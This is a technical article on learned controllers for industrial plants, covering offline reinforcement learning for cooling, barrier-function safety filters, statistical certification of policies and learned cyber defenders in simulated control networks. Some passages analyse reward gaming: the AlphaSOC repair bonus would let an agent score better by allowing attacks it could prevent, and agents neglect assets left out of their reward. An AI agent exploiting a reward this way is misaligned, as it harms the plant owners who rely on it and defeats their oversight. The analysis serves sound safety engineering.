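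In these tests, DeepThermal only recommended settings, and the operators decided what to change. Its screen shows the current value of each control variable above the recommended one and marks large differences in red and medium ones in yellow. The plants' safe operation therefore depended on both the operators and the agent. It is unclear how closely the operators could check the advice. The system at Langfang covered more than 70 control variables, whereas operators at Yokkaichi judged settings for two valves.

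### Air-cooling units under direct control

The data-centre agent had more authority because it sent commands directly to the equipment in two server rooms that host a large video-sharing website (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ICLR 2025). Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which use chilled water to cool the air they blow towards the servers. Every five minutes, the agent set the fan speed and water-valve opening for each unit under its control.

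The team had about 180,000 samples from 20 months in Room A and 140,000 from 15 months in Room B. Conventional PID controllers had run both rooms with set points that staff rarely changed, so the records covered a narrow range of actions. An agent that only stayed close to those actions would have had little room to improve.

To get more out of these records, the team built some physical knowledge into the model. A graph links each temperature sensor to neighbouring sensors and to the cooling units that affect it. The model also has to respect time-reversal symmetry, the principle that the basic laws of physics work equally well forwards and backwards in time. It compresses the sensor readings into a shorter list of numbers *z* and the unit settings into another list *u*. One network, *f*, predicts how *z* will change over the next step. Another, *g*, starts from the predicted result and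 works backwards. Training penalises any disagreement between them:

$$\ell = \big\| f(z,u) + g\big(z + f(z,u),\,u\big) \big\|^2$$

If *f* predicts that a value will rise by 0.3, *g* should predict a change of −0.3 for the reverse step. If *g* instead predicts −0.1, the mismatch is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.04.

The reversibility check requires only that the model can reverse its own predictions, even though a real server room is not reversible in the everyday sense, since warm and cold air do not unmix by themselves. A model could pass the check and still be wrong, for example if both of its networks agreed on a change of 0.3 when the true change was 1. The check is still useful when data is scarce, because it rules out many models that fit the records by accident. In the team's tests, it reduced prediction errors, and policies trained with it saved more energy.

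The same penalty then helps to choose the agent's actions. The policy π maximises

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2 - \ell$$

The middle term keeps the policy near the recorded action *a*, and the last term steers it away from actions on which the forward and backward predictions differ. The weight λ determines how far the agent may depart from the records to get a higher score.

### The size of the saving

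The agent ran for more than 2,000 hours in total between January and December 2024. Zhan and colleagues found that the air-cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy per unit of server energy under the agent than under PID control. Much of the saving came from running the fans more slowly and opening the water valves slightly wider. A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% cuts its power by 27%.

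The air-cooling units are a small part of the cooling system. They drew about 25 kW in Room A and 37 kW in Room B, while the servers drew 550 and 610 kW, so the saving equalled about 1% of the servers' electricity. These figures exclude the chillers and cooling towers that supply the cold water, and opening the valves wider could in principle shift work to them. The team found that pump speed and water temperature stayed steady when the agent took over, which suggests that this did not happen, but neither reading measures the chillers' electricity use.

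The highest savings, 20 and 21%, came when the agent controlled every unit. These runs lasted 55 hours in Room B and 24 hours in Room A, in late October and November, and their baseline was two days of PID control in May. The fairest comparison is probably from early May, when the agent took over four units in each room the day after the PID baseline and saved 14 to 18%. In the longest comparison, the agent controlled four of Room B's ten units for 14 days, then PID controllers ran them for another 14. The agent used less energy at every level of server load.

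No later measurement of either system seems to be public. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) repeats the 14–21% figure in its review of earlier work. On the project's website, Zhan and colleagues advertise jobs at an industrial AI start-up that the Tsinghua team is building.

### A temperature limit inside the reward

The cold aisles, which supply the servers' cooling air, had to stay below 25 °C. The agent's reward included a penalty for each temperature sensor there, proportional to ln(1 + e^(T − 25)), where T is the sensor's reading in °C.

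| Cold-aisle temperature (°C) | 23 | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty before weighting | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 2.13 |

The penalty applies near the 25 °C limit as well as above it, which encourages the agent to keep some margin. But it rises smoothly through the limit, so a large enough energy saving could outweigh the penalty for a small violation. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty "may not be sufficient to ensure safety under certain special conditions". The cold aisles stayed below the limit throughout the 2,000 hours of production runs, but by the rule of three, that result is compatible at 95% confidence with an average of one violation every four weeks.

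As a safeguard, the data centre's operator let the agent control four units in each room at first, then six, and all of them only after it had performed well. Until then, the units still under PID control could compensate for some of its mistakes. The system also averaged the agent's last five outputs before sending a command, which protects the equipment from abrupt changes. But the agent produces only one output every five minutes, so a new setting reaches full effect after 20 minutes, which is slow if a neighbouring unit has just failed.

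The team compared its agent with other methods on a small test installation of 22 servers and one cooling unit, where overheating would not affect customers. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Zhan's agent stayed within the limit in every test, but two other agents trained on the same records let the cold aisle get too warm. One of them used Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning, which makes an agent cautious about actions missing from the records, but an action can be well recorded and still lead to a temperature above the limit.

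### Is offline learning the safe route?

Offline learning removes one hazard, because a half-trained agent never controls the plant. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, prefer it to training in a simulator for chemical processes, partly because good simulators are expensive to build and maintain. But they warn that the finished policy can fail when it meets disturbances that the data lack. Their simulated reactor settled away from the set point under two standard offline methods, even though both stayed within the data, one by only imitating recorded actions and the other by evaluating only recorded actions. They addressed this by correcting the policy's actions at run time.

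Emergencies are the most important gap in the data. If a cooling unit had failed twice in Room A's 20 months of records, for an hour each time, only 24 of the 180,000 samples would cover those failures. They would also show only how the existing controllers and staff responded, and the staff's response can mislead an agent. The method of Chan and colleagues, for example, values each action on the assumption that historical practice continues afterwards. If operators always stepped in when an aisle reached 26 °C, the records would make 26 °C look fairly harmless, even though the agent may have replaced those operators.

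A longer record would contain more emergencies, but it would also describe older equipment. DeepThermal left out very old data because wear and modifications had changed the plants, and both systems are designed to be retrained every few months on fresh records. If a dangerous event happens once every five years on average, a two-year record has about a two-in-three chance of missing it. Engineers could keep old emergencies in the training data, but the agent might then learn how a boiler behaved before its last overhaul.

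It is also hard to judge a policy before it runs. One approach is to look for stretches of the records in which the old controller happened to act as the new policy would have. If the two agree on half the steps, only about one in 1,000 ten-step stretches (50 minutes of data-centre control) matches throughout. The benchmark study *NeoRL* (2021) found that the evaluation methods of the time were hardly better than picking a policy at random. Bloor and colleagues describe such methods as potentially valuable but underexplored in process engineering.

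The cooling team screened its policies against recorded data before using them. It also tuned the setting behind λ during its experiments and kept the best-performing version for long-term control. Because the project used no simulation, the engineers probably did some of this tuning by trial and error on real equipment, though with finished policies and a narrow range of settings.

A policy learned from records may also bring no benefit. *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading offline methods on seven simulated tasks with realistic difficulties such as delays and data recorded under very cautious control. The methods often struggled to beat the controller that had produced the records. Data from a plant that already runs well under tight control is the safest to learn from, but also the least informative.

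Some engineers therefore use the records only as a starting point. Bloor and colleagues describe an agent for an industrial distillation column that was trained on historical data and then fine-tuned on the live process. Lademann and colleagues think learning on the real network would be feasible at Darmstadt too, provided the agent can explore safely and learn from few samples. How gradually an owner can hand over control depends on the equipment. A server room has ten or eleven cooling units, so the agent could start with four and leave the rest to PID. A boiler has a single furnace, and the settings all affect the same fire, so advising an operator is a more natural first step.

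## Limiting and certifying a learned controller

Giving an agent control of four cooling units instead of ten limits how much equipment a bad policy can affect, but not what it can do with those four. Engineers can restrict the agent's commands, either by penalising violations during training or by checking each command before it reaches the plant. They can also refuse to install a policy until it has passed a test. Two recent experiments on simulated chemical processes build on these ideas, one by correcting a policy's commands while it runs and the other by determining whether to deploy a policy.

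### A penalty that works on average

The usual way to train an agent under an average limit is the Lagrangian method, which puts an adjustable price on violations. If J_r is the expected total reward, J_c the expected total of violations and κ the ceiling on that total, the agent maximises

$$L = J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - \kappa)$$

and after each round the training program adjusts the price λ:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - \kappa)\big)$$

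Suppose the heated tank may spend an average of one minute a day above its temperature limit, and the step size η is 0.1. If a policy averages 11 minutes, the penalty for each minute above the limit rises by one point. Once the average drops to half a minute, the penalty falls by 0.05 points, and running close to the limit becomes slightly more attractive again. The method therefore steers the average towards the allowed one minute a day rather than towards zero.

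*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out that agents trained this way often break the limit while they learn. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) measured this on simulated robot cars. Under the standard method, the violation rate during training ranged from 47 to 90% across four tasks. A better rule for adjusting the penalty cut it to between 21 and 50%. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out training this way on a live plant.

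The method is still worth using in simulation. A policy that has learned to keep away from a limit will need less correction later.

### A filter that checks every action

A safety filter sits between the policy and the equipment. It needs a barrier function *b*, which measures the remaining margin: positive inside the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. It also needs a model *f* that predicts the next state. At each step it solves

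$$\min_{u \in U}\; \|u - u_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b\big(f(x,u)\big) \ge (1-a)\,b(x)$$

The filter finds the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, subject to the limit that the margin shrinks by no more than a fraction *a*, between 0 and 1. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed this kind of condition for controllers that act in steps and used it to guide a two-legged robot past moving obstacles.

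Applying this condition over *k* steps guarantees a margin of at least (1 − *a*)ᵏ times the original one, which never becomes negative. Unlike the Lagrangian method, the filter applies the condition at every step, whatever the policy has learned.

Suppose the tank has a floor area of 1 square metre and a level limit of 2.0 m, the gauge reads 1.5 m, and *a* is 0.2. The margin is 0.5 m and must still be at least 0.4 m after the next step, so the level may rise by at most 0.1 m, which is 100 litres of liquid. The filter would reduce a proposed rise of 0.25 m to 0.1 m and leave one of 0.05 m unchanged. With a single tank, the optimisation reduces to taking the smaller of two numbers, which any PLC can do.

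A smaller *a* keeps the process further from its limit, as Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions*. The filter would allow a rise of only 2.5 cm at 0.05, but at 1 it would let the policy fill the tank to the brim in one step. Computing time is unlikely to be an obstacle in most plants, since Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues solved a harder problem with many barrier conditions ten times a second on a mobile robot's onboard computer.

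### A wrong gauge or a wrong model

The filter protects the level that the gauge reports. If the gauge reads 0.2 m low and the policy keeps asking for more liquid, the tank fills like this:

| Step | Gauge reading (m) | True level (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.99 | 2.19 |

The true level exceeds the limit at the fifth step and approaches 2.2 m, while all the filter's checks pass. A separate level switch at 2.1 m, with its own sensor, would stop the filling at the eighth step.

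Whether an error in the model lets the level exceed the limit depends on the kind of error. If heating coils took up half the tank's floor area and the model ignored them, each step would raise the level by twice the predicted amount. The margin would shrink by 40% a step instead of 20%, but it would never reach zero. A steady inflow that the model omits can push the level past the limit. If a leaking valve adds 3 cm every step and the policy always fills the tank as fast as the filter allows, the level settles at 2.15 m, where the filter requires just enough drainage to cancel the leak. With *a* at 0.1, it would settle at 2.30 m. The more cautious setting leads to the larger violation because a lower *a* slows the correction of an overshoot as well as the approach to the limit.

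Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, say that their method needs a full measurement or estimate of the state. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, relax this assumption by building the possible measurement error into the condition, and they tested this on a Segway that estimated its own state from a stereo camera. On the tank, if engineers know that the gauge is never off by more than 0.2 m, they can set the filter's limit at 1.8 m and leave a tenth of the tank unused. Bloor and colleagues describe process-control studies that tune such safety margins, called backoffs, until the limits hold with a chosen probability.

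These remedies need a bound on the error. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves its guarantee only for small errors, and warns that too much robustness makes the commands swing sharply in response to tiny changes in the readings. No reasonable margin covers the error from a gauge that is stuck at an old reading.

### When no valve setting is good enough

The filter also works only if some acceptable action exists. Suppose an upstream unit suddenly sends enough liquid to raise the level by 0.45 m a step, and the outlet can lower it by at most 0.3 m. The level will rise by at least 0.15 m, but at a reading of 1.5 m the filter allows a rise of only 0.1 m. The optimisation then has no solution, and *FAITH* (2026) points out that the formula does not define which action would do the least harm. Engineers have to choose a fallback beforehand, such as opening the outlet fully and calling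 the operator.

Zeng and colleagues explain that a larger *a* makes a solution more likely but protects less. Here an *a* of 0.3 would allow the first rise of 0.15 m, but at the next step the margin would be 0.35 m and the allowance 0.105 m, so the filter would again have no solution. The underlying fault is in the barrier function. "Distance to the brim" is valid only if the outlet can always keep up with the inflow. Otherwise the function must reserve room for the largest surge the tank may have to absorb.

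Finding a valid function is much harder for a reactor. A hot mixture may produce heat faster than the cooling can remove it while its temperature is still below the limit, so the margin must also depend on the reactant concentrations. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) notes that, in general, suitable barrier functions are often difficult to find and the ones found usually exclude many safe states. Excluding safe states can reduce a plant's production.

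### Training behind a filter

A filter that is active during training changes what the agent learns. On the tank, the filter changes requests for 0.15 m and 0.25 m to 0.1 m. Both earn the same reward, so the agent gets no sign that 0.15 m was closer to acceptable. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents trained this way often outperform agents trained with a constant penalty or none.

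If the agent is trained with the filter as part of its environment, it can learn a policy that is safe only while the filter corrects its unsafe actions. Anyone who bypasses the filter for maintenance should therefore also switch off the agent.

### Correcting a reactor with a learned cost

Durkin and colleagues simulated a reactor that settled away from its set point under offline RL. They had no barrier function for the reactor, and in July 2025 they proposed learning a correction from the same records used to train the policy.

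The reactor is a stirred tank of one cubic metre in which a monomer turns into polymer and gives off heat. Every half hour the policy changes the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. The reaction runs away at about 365 K. The tests covered a start-up and two changes of product grade, with temperature targets of 350 and 355 K. For each of the three tasks, the records came from 100 simulated runs under conventional controllers with randomly chosen settings, some of them poor.

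Durkin and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a cost *ĉ*, the distance from the polymer target plus the distance from the temperature target. When the policy proposes an action *u* in state *s*, the correction moves it a small step downhill on that cost:

$$u' = u - \eta\,\nabla_u\, \hat c(s,u)$$

If the predicted cost falls by 2 for each extra unit of initiator and η is 0.05, the correction adds 0.1 units. The network's structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, so downhill steps cannot get trapped in a local minimum above the lowest cost.

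The convex network predicted the cost less accurately than an ordinary one, with an average error of 2.20 against 0.47, but corrections based on it brought the reactor to its target more reliably. The slopes of the two networks with respect to the coolant often had opposite signs. Because most of the cost depends on the reactor's current state, a network can predict the cost well and still be wrong about which way to adjust the coolant. Engineers who approved a correction because its network predicted the cost accurately could therefore install one that heats a reactor in need of cooling.

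The scores below run from 0, the worst conventional run in the records, to 100, the best.

| Policy | Start-up | Grade change down | Grade change up | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the records | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Offline RL | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Offline RL, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.0 |

The correction substantially improved a weak policy but did not improve a strong one on average. Durkin and colleagues give the last mean as 92.3, but the three scores in that row average 92.0. The better reason to correct a strong policy is that its worst start-up run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

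They call the correction a safety layer, and the temperature stayed within safe bounds in all their corrected runs on the hardest task. But the cost measures only distance from the target. With a target of 355 K, the cost is the same at 350 K and 360 K, although the reactor is merely slow at 350 K and halfway to running away at 360 K. The corrected imitation policy also overshot its targets more than the uncorrected one, because the correction made it more aggressive. No condition limits how close the reactor may come to 365 K, and there is no proof that the cost keeps falling. A barrier condition could be added if someone can write one for this reactor.

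### Testing a policy before anyone installs it

Filters and corrections act on one command at a time. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a finished policy and returns one of three verdicts: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain, in which case a conventional controller runs the process. Jang, Baek and colleagues tried this on a paper-machine simulator built from production data and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables and 21 built-in disturbances.

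The owner first writes a "deployment contract" that describes the conditions the policy must handle, 70% of them normal and 30% stressful, and sets the largest acceptable share of failures, here 5%. For the paper machine, a condition *x* is a combination of sensor noise, delay and drift. The policy's score in each condition starts at 1 and loses points for broken limits, bad worst cases and slow recovery. A score below *h* = 0.8 counts as a failure.

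Testing every combination would waste most of the effort on conditions that are obviously safe or obviously hopeless. The program therefore fits a statistical model to the runs so far, which gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ for every untested condition. It then simulates the condition with the highest value of

$$-|\mu(x) - h| + \beta\,\sigma(x) + \gamma\,w(x)$$

This value is high where the policy is close to the pass mark, where the model's prediction is uncertain, and where the contract makes the condition common (*w*). Jang and colleagues needed about 152 simulated runs per policy, while the other search methods took between 185 and 320. However, the weight γ grows during the search, and the last term can eventually outweigh the other two. Late in the search, rare conditions may get few tests even if the policy is close to failing in them.

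A neural network converts the search results into a risk estimate between 0 and 1. The team tested the network on 500 other policies whose true failure rates they had measured on fresh conditions. They recorded how much it had underestimated each policy's risk, sorted these shortfalls from smallest to largest, and took the 451st as a safety margin *q*. This is a form of conformal risk control, a family of methods that use past prediction errors to bound future ones. Suppose *q* is 0.02. An estimated risk of 0.01 becomes 0.03 with the margin, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the program approves the policy for deployment. An estimate of 0.04 becomes 0.06, so the program abstains. An estimate of 0.2 is above the limit even without the margin, so the program rejects the policy.

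Of the policies the program approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method. The program reached a definite verdict on 88.6% of policies and abstained on 11.4%. Jang and colleagues do not separate approvals from rejections within the 88.6%, so the share of policies refused deployment is at least 11.4% and probably higher. Without the option to abstain, 16.4% of approved policies were unsafe. Abstaining does not guarantee safety, because robust model predictive control, the type of controller that then takes over, had an unsafe rate of 11.2% in the same comparison.

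### What the certificate states

The guarantee is

$$P(\text{verdict is deploy and the policy is unsafe}) \le 0.10$$

The probability refers to the whole population of policies. If an owner tested 1,000 similar policies, on average no more than 100 would be both approved and unsafe. If the test approved only 400 of them, as many as a quarter of the approved policies could be unsafe without violating the guarantee. If fewer than 10% of the policies were unsafe, a test that approved every policy would also satisfy the guarantee.

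A plant owner wants to know whether the one policy running at their plant is safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), which offers a related guarantee, argues that averages are the natural basis for judging whether a policy is safe across a population. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) objects that controlling risk on average can fail for a given deployment if results vary widely, and proposes a bound that applies to the individual deployment with high probability. Strictly, that bound holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. An average may be good enough for a vendor with hundreds of similar installations, but it is not good enough for the neighbours of a single reactor.

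"Unsafe" also has a narrow meaning. A policy counts as safe if it fails in no more than 5% of the contract's conditions, and failure means a low weighted score rather than a broken limit. The rate of broken limits has a weight of 0.5, so if the other two terms were zero, a policy could break limits 30% of the time and still score 0.85. The other terms would normally rise as well, but the definition doesn't require a policy to always stay within any particular limit.

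These failure rates are also far higher than engineers accept for safety functions. An episode on the simulated paper machine lasts eight hours, so failing in 5% of episodes means one failure every 160 hours on average. That is about 600 times the highest rate of dangerous failure allowed at SIL 1. The comparison is harsh, because most of these failures would produce bad paper rather than cause accidents, but a certificate of this kind still cannot replace a safety instrumented system.

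The proof requires four assumptions. The least demanding is that the acceptable failure rate is below 50%. The conditions used for calibration must be separate from those used in the search, and the risk network must not change afterwards. Most importantly, the new policy must be exchangeable with the 500 calibration policies, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes it from them. Those 500 came from 18 training configurations, each repeated with about 28 random starting points. An engineer breaks this assumption by training 30 policies and submitting the one with the best simulated score, or by switching to a new algorithm. Most teams pick the best of many policies, so this may be the hardest assumption to meet.

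### Changed plants, false readings and untested faults

Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the simulator. They also measured the effect of a mismatch between real conditions and the contract. A 10% mismatch raised the share of approved policies that were unsafe from 4.4% to 7.2%. A 30% mismatch raised it to 19.4%, or to 9.2% with continued recalibration on recent data. Fouled heat exchangers, a new catalyst or a different feedstock could cause such a mismatch, and the certificate does not expire automatically when this happens.

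The controller can also cause the mismatch. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies a tool for power grids that skips the full safety check whenever a fast risk score is low enough. Engineers would calibrate the cut-off on past operation. If a learned controller then runs the grid under more stress, the same score corresponds to a higher true risk, and the tool skips checks it should have made. The proposed remedy is to audit a fresh sample of the grid's operation under the new controller. The heating network at Darmstadt had a similar problem, because its agent used the storage tank in a way the old rules never had.

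False data defeats both a filter and a certificate. The paper-machine tests included sensor noise, delayed actuators and drift, each within a set range. A gauge stuck at a plausible value is a different fault, as is a reading falsified by an intruder. Certifying a policy against drift does not show that it can handle either one.

The same applies to any fault missing from the contract. If the contract gives a condition zero probability, the certificate is the same however badly the policy would handle it. The Tennessee Eastman tests drew on a list of 21 disturbances, plus noise and sticking valves, but a real plant can fail in other ways. Adding more conditions to the contract helps only up to a point, because the search method can handle only about five to ten kinds of stress at once. By the rule of three, even 500 randomly drawn conditions without a failure would be consistent with a failure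 rate of up to 0.6% within the contract, and would give no bound outside it.

Jang and colleagues recommend first running an approved policy in shadow mode, where it computes commands that nobody carries out, and abstaining or recalibrating whenever the plant leaves the validated contract. Both responses depend on someone noticing the departure. A sudden change of feedstock appears in the plant's records, but a slowly fouling coil or a gauge that drifts a millimetre a day may go unnoticed until the policy is already using inaccurate information about the process.

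## A learned defender for a simulated plant network

Engineers can list most of the disturbances a process controller will meet, but to train a program that defends the control network, they also have to invent an attacker. Most of the public evidence on learned defenders comes from simulations. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (Mern, Hatch and colleagues, 2021) describes an early simulation that covers a whole control network. The team, from Stanford University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, trained an agent called the "automated cyber security orchestrator" to investigate alerts and clean compromised machines. Later research that draws on this work includes *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, in which Symes Thompson, Caron and colleagues (2024) look for policies that still work when the layout of the network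 changes.

### Eighty-three devices and a scripted intruder

The simulated network covers two levels of the Purdue model. Level 2 has 25 workstations and three servers, and level 1 has five operator stations and 50 PLCs. Each PLC is running normally, disrupted or destroyed, but the simulator does not model the physical process it would control, such as a tank or furnace. Each time step is one hour, and a run lasts up to 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

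The attacker starts with control of one workstation and follows a script in which it spreads to other machines, searches for information about the process, gains the privileges it needs and finally attacks the PLCs. If the defender takes back machines that a phase depends on, the attacker returns to an earlier phase. Preparation can take months and the final attack only hours, so the defender has to succeed during the preparation.

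The alerts are a poor guide to what the attacker is doing. A compromised machine has a 10% chance of raising an alert, and most of the attacker's preparatory steps raise one 5% of the time or less. The detection system also produces random false alarms, with an hourly chance of 5% at the lowest severity, 0.5% at the middle one and 0.25% at the highest. If those rates apply to the network as a whole, a full run contains nearly 290 false alarms.

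A simple scan finds malware on an infected machine only 3% of the time. A human analyst takes eight hours and finds it half the time, or a quarter of the time if the attacker has covered its tracks. The defender can also skip the investigation and reboot a machine, reset its passwords, move it to a quarantine network or re-image it (wipe the disk and reinstall the software).

### From alerts to a decision

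The agent does not read the alerts directly. A filter first converts them into probabilities, using Bayes' rule to update an estimate *b* of each machine's condition every hour:

$$b_t(s) \;\propto\; P(o_t \mid s, a_t)\sum_{s'} P(s \mid s', \mu, a_t)\, b_{t-1}(s')$$

Here *s* is a possible condition, such as clean or under the attacker's control, *o* is the latest alert or lack of one, and *a* is the defender's latest action on that machine. There are far too many combinations of conditions across the network for an exact calculation, so the filter uses a summary μ, such as the number of machines that are probably compromised.

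Suppose a workstation has a 1% chance of being compromised, and compromised machines raise an alert in 10% of hours while clean ones do so in 0.2%. One alert raises the probability of compromise to 34%, and a second an hour later raises it to 96%. If there is no alert in the second hour, the probability only falls to 31%, because compromised machines also raise no alert in 90% of hours.

The filter learned these rates from 1,000 simulated attacks in which Mern and colleagues recorded the true condition of every machine. Plant owners have no such record, so someone else would have to supply a monitoring system to do the filter's job. The agent's results depend on how well that system works.

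A neural network then estimates the long-run value of every possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. There are 329 actions: seven for each of the 30 workstations and operator stations, six for each server, two for each PLC, and doing nothing. All machines of the same type share one set of weights, so the neural network does not grow when the plant adds computers. A component called attention makes the estimates for each machine depend on information about the others. For instance, if a server is probably compromised, cleaning a workstation that the attacker could have used to reach it may be worth more.

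This attention-based design seems to matter a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Control Network Cyber Security Orchestration* (Mern, Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes a first version of the project and compares the design with a more conventional neural network that had nearly twice as many weights. PLCs were out of normal operation for a total of five to six hours per run under the conventional network, but always ran normally under the attention-based one.

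The later agent trained for 1.25 million steps, or about 143 years of plant time, which took roughly 100 hours on a cloud computer. Even so, it could not learn a useful policy from its main reward, because a mistake in the first week might not lead to the loss of a PLC until months later. The team added a second reward during training that changed whenever the attacker gained or lost a machine. Under a known theorem, rewards of this general type leave the best policy unchanged. The printed formula differs slightly from the one the theorem covers and amounts to a penalty for each hour a machine stays compromised, which most owners would probably want anyway.

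### Prices in the reward formula

Each hour the agent receives

$$r = \left(1 - 0.05\,n_{\text{disrupted}} - 0.1\,n_{\text{destroyed}}\right) + 0.1\left(1 - \sum_a \text{cost}(a)\right)$$

plus a bonus if the run reaches its time limit. The first bracket falls with each PLC the attacker disrupts or destroys. The second falls with the cost of each defensive action completed in that hour, which the team set after consulting a small group of security researchers. Multiplying the action costs by 0.1 gives the prices the agent actually faces:

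| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| One PLC disrupted | 0.05 every hour |
| One PLC destroyed | 0.1 every hour |
| Re-imaging a server | 0.005 or 0.01, once |
| Re-imaging a workstation or operator station | 0.005, once |
| Replacing a destroyed PLC | 0.004, once |
| Resetting a PLC | 0.002, once |
| Rebooting a workstation | 0.001, once |

The paper gives the unweighted cost of re-imaging a server as 0.05 in the main text and 0.1 in an appendix. An hour of disruption to one PLC therefore counts as much as ten server re-images under the first figure and five under the second.

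The team's first version shows how loosely such a rate is constrained. In it, Mern and colleagues multiplied the two brackets instead of adding them, set the penalty for a disrupted PLC at 0.04 and did not discount the action penalties. With everything else running, an hour of disruption reduced the reward slightly less than one server re-image did. The penalty for a disrupted PLC, measured in re-images, therefore rose about twelvefold between two papers from the same year, on essentially the same simulated plant.

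The later set of penalties favours an aggressive defender. Suppose an attacker left on a workstation would eventually disrupt ten PLCs for a day. The defender would lose 12 points for that disruption, but only 0.005 for re-imaging the workstation. Ignoring discounting, re-imaging is worthwhile whenever the probability of the disruption exceeds 0.04%, or one in 2,400. An agent trained with these penalties is likely to intervene often on very little evidence.

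### What a plant owner would change

An owner could start by converting the points into money. If re-imaging a server costs $2,000 in lost work, the formula values an hour of one PLC at $10,000 to $20,000. It applies the same value to all 50 PLCs. That value may be about right for a PLC on a production line, but it is too high for one that runs a car park barrier and far too low for one that controls a furnace.

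In 2022 several of the Johns Hopkins researchers took a different approach in *AlphaSOC* (Silva, Hickert and colleagues). They set the penalty for each device according to its importance in a physical simulation of the equipment. The penalty applied at the same rate whether an attacker or the defender had taken the device offline. The reward also included a point for each correct repair, which is riskier. If the penalty for an unimportant device is 0.01 points a second and the agent repairs it after 25 seconds, the agent gains a net 0.75 points from the attack. As a result, an agent that could prevent such attacks would score better by letting them happen.

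The penalty for destruction needs the most work. The hourly penalty for a destroyed PLC is only twice that for a disrupted one, and the penalty for replacing it is smaller than for reinstalling a workstation. Those figures might suit a spare controller from the storeroom, but not a made-to-order compressor that the PLC was running. The formula also omits injury, so the agent treats a tampered burner the same as a tampered conveyor belt.

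The penalty for taking operator stations offline is also too small. Re-imaging all five at once would leave the operators unable to see the process, yet the penalty would be 0.025 points, the same as for disrupting a single PLC for half an hour. A larger penalty would help, but an owner would do better to remove the option through action masking, which Darmstadt used to keep its generators running. Masking could stop the agent from taking the last working operator station offline or from resetting any PLC while its process is starting up.

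An agent has no incentive to protect whatever its owner leaves out of the reward. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, using CAGE 2, a widely used simulated network with office, enterprise and operational machines. They deliberately excluded the database, login and front-end servers from the reward. The resulting agent scored higher than every other defender they tested, but the excluded servers fared about as badly as they did under an agent that only watched.

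They then compared two ways of correcting the omission. One was to retrain the agent with a bonus for protecting the servers. On a network of 16 machines, the retrained agent chose protective actions in about 91% of steps, but on the largest networks, of up to 61 machines, this share collapsed towards zero. The other was to leave the trained policy alone and mix it at run time with a second policy that protects the servers:

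$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o)$$

With α at 1, the agent chose protective actions in nearly every step at every network size, but defended the rest of the network less well. An operator could raise α during a hazardous start-up and lower it afterwards without retraining the agent. Mujtaba and colleagues also tested an automatic switch that sets α to 1 once the attacker has hit a protected server. With this switch, the agent chose protective actions in about half of the steps, hardly more than with a constant α of 0.5. Switching only after the first hit may be acceptable for a server that staff can restore from a backup, but it is too late for equipment that an attacker can destroy.

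### One hundred attacks on each defender

Mern and colleagues compared the agent with three other defenders over 100 simulated attacks each. The first was a playbook, a fixed list of responses to each type of alert, which alternated scans and repairs until a machine raised no more alerts. The second, an "expert" policy, used the same filter as the agent but chose its actions by hand-written rules. The third, a semi-random policy, ignored the alerts and acted on randomly chosen machines.

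| Defender | PLCs lost | Disruption cost per hour | Machines compromised, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 0.0 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Playbook | 0.0 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Expert rules with the filter | 5.6 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Semi-random | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

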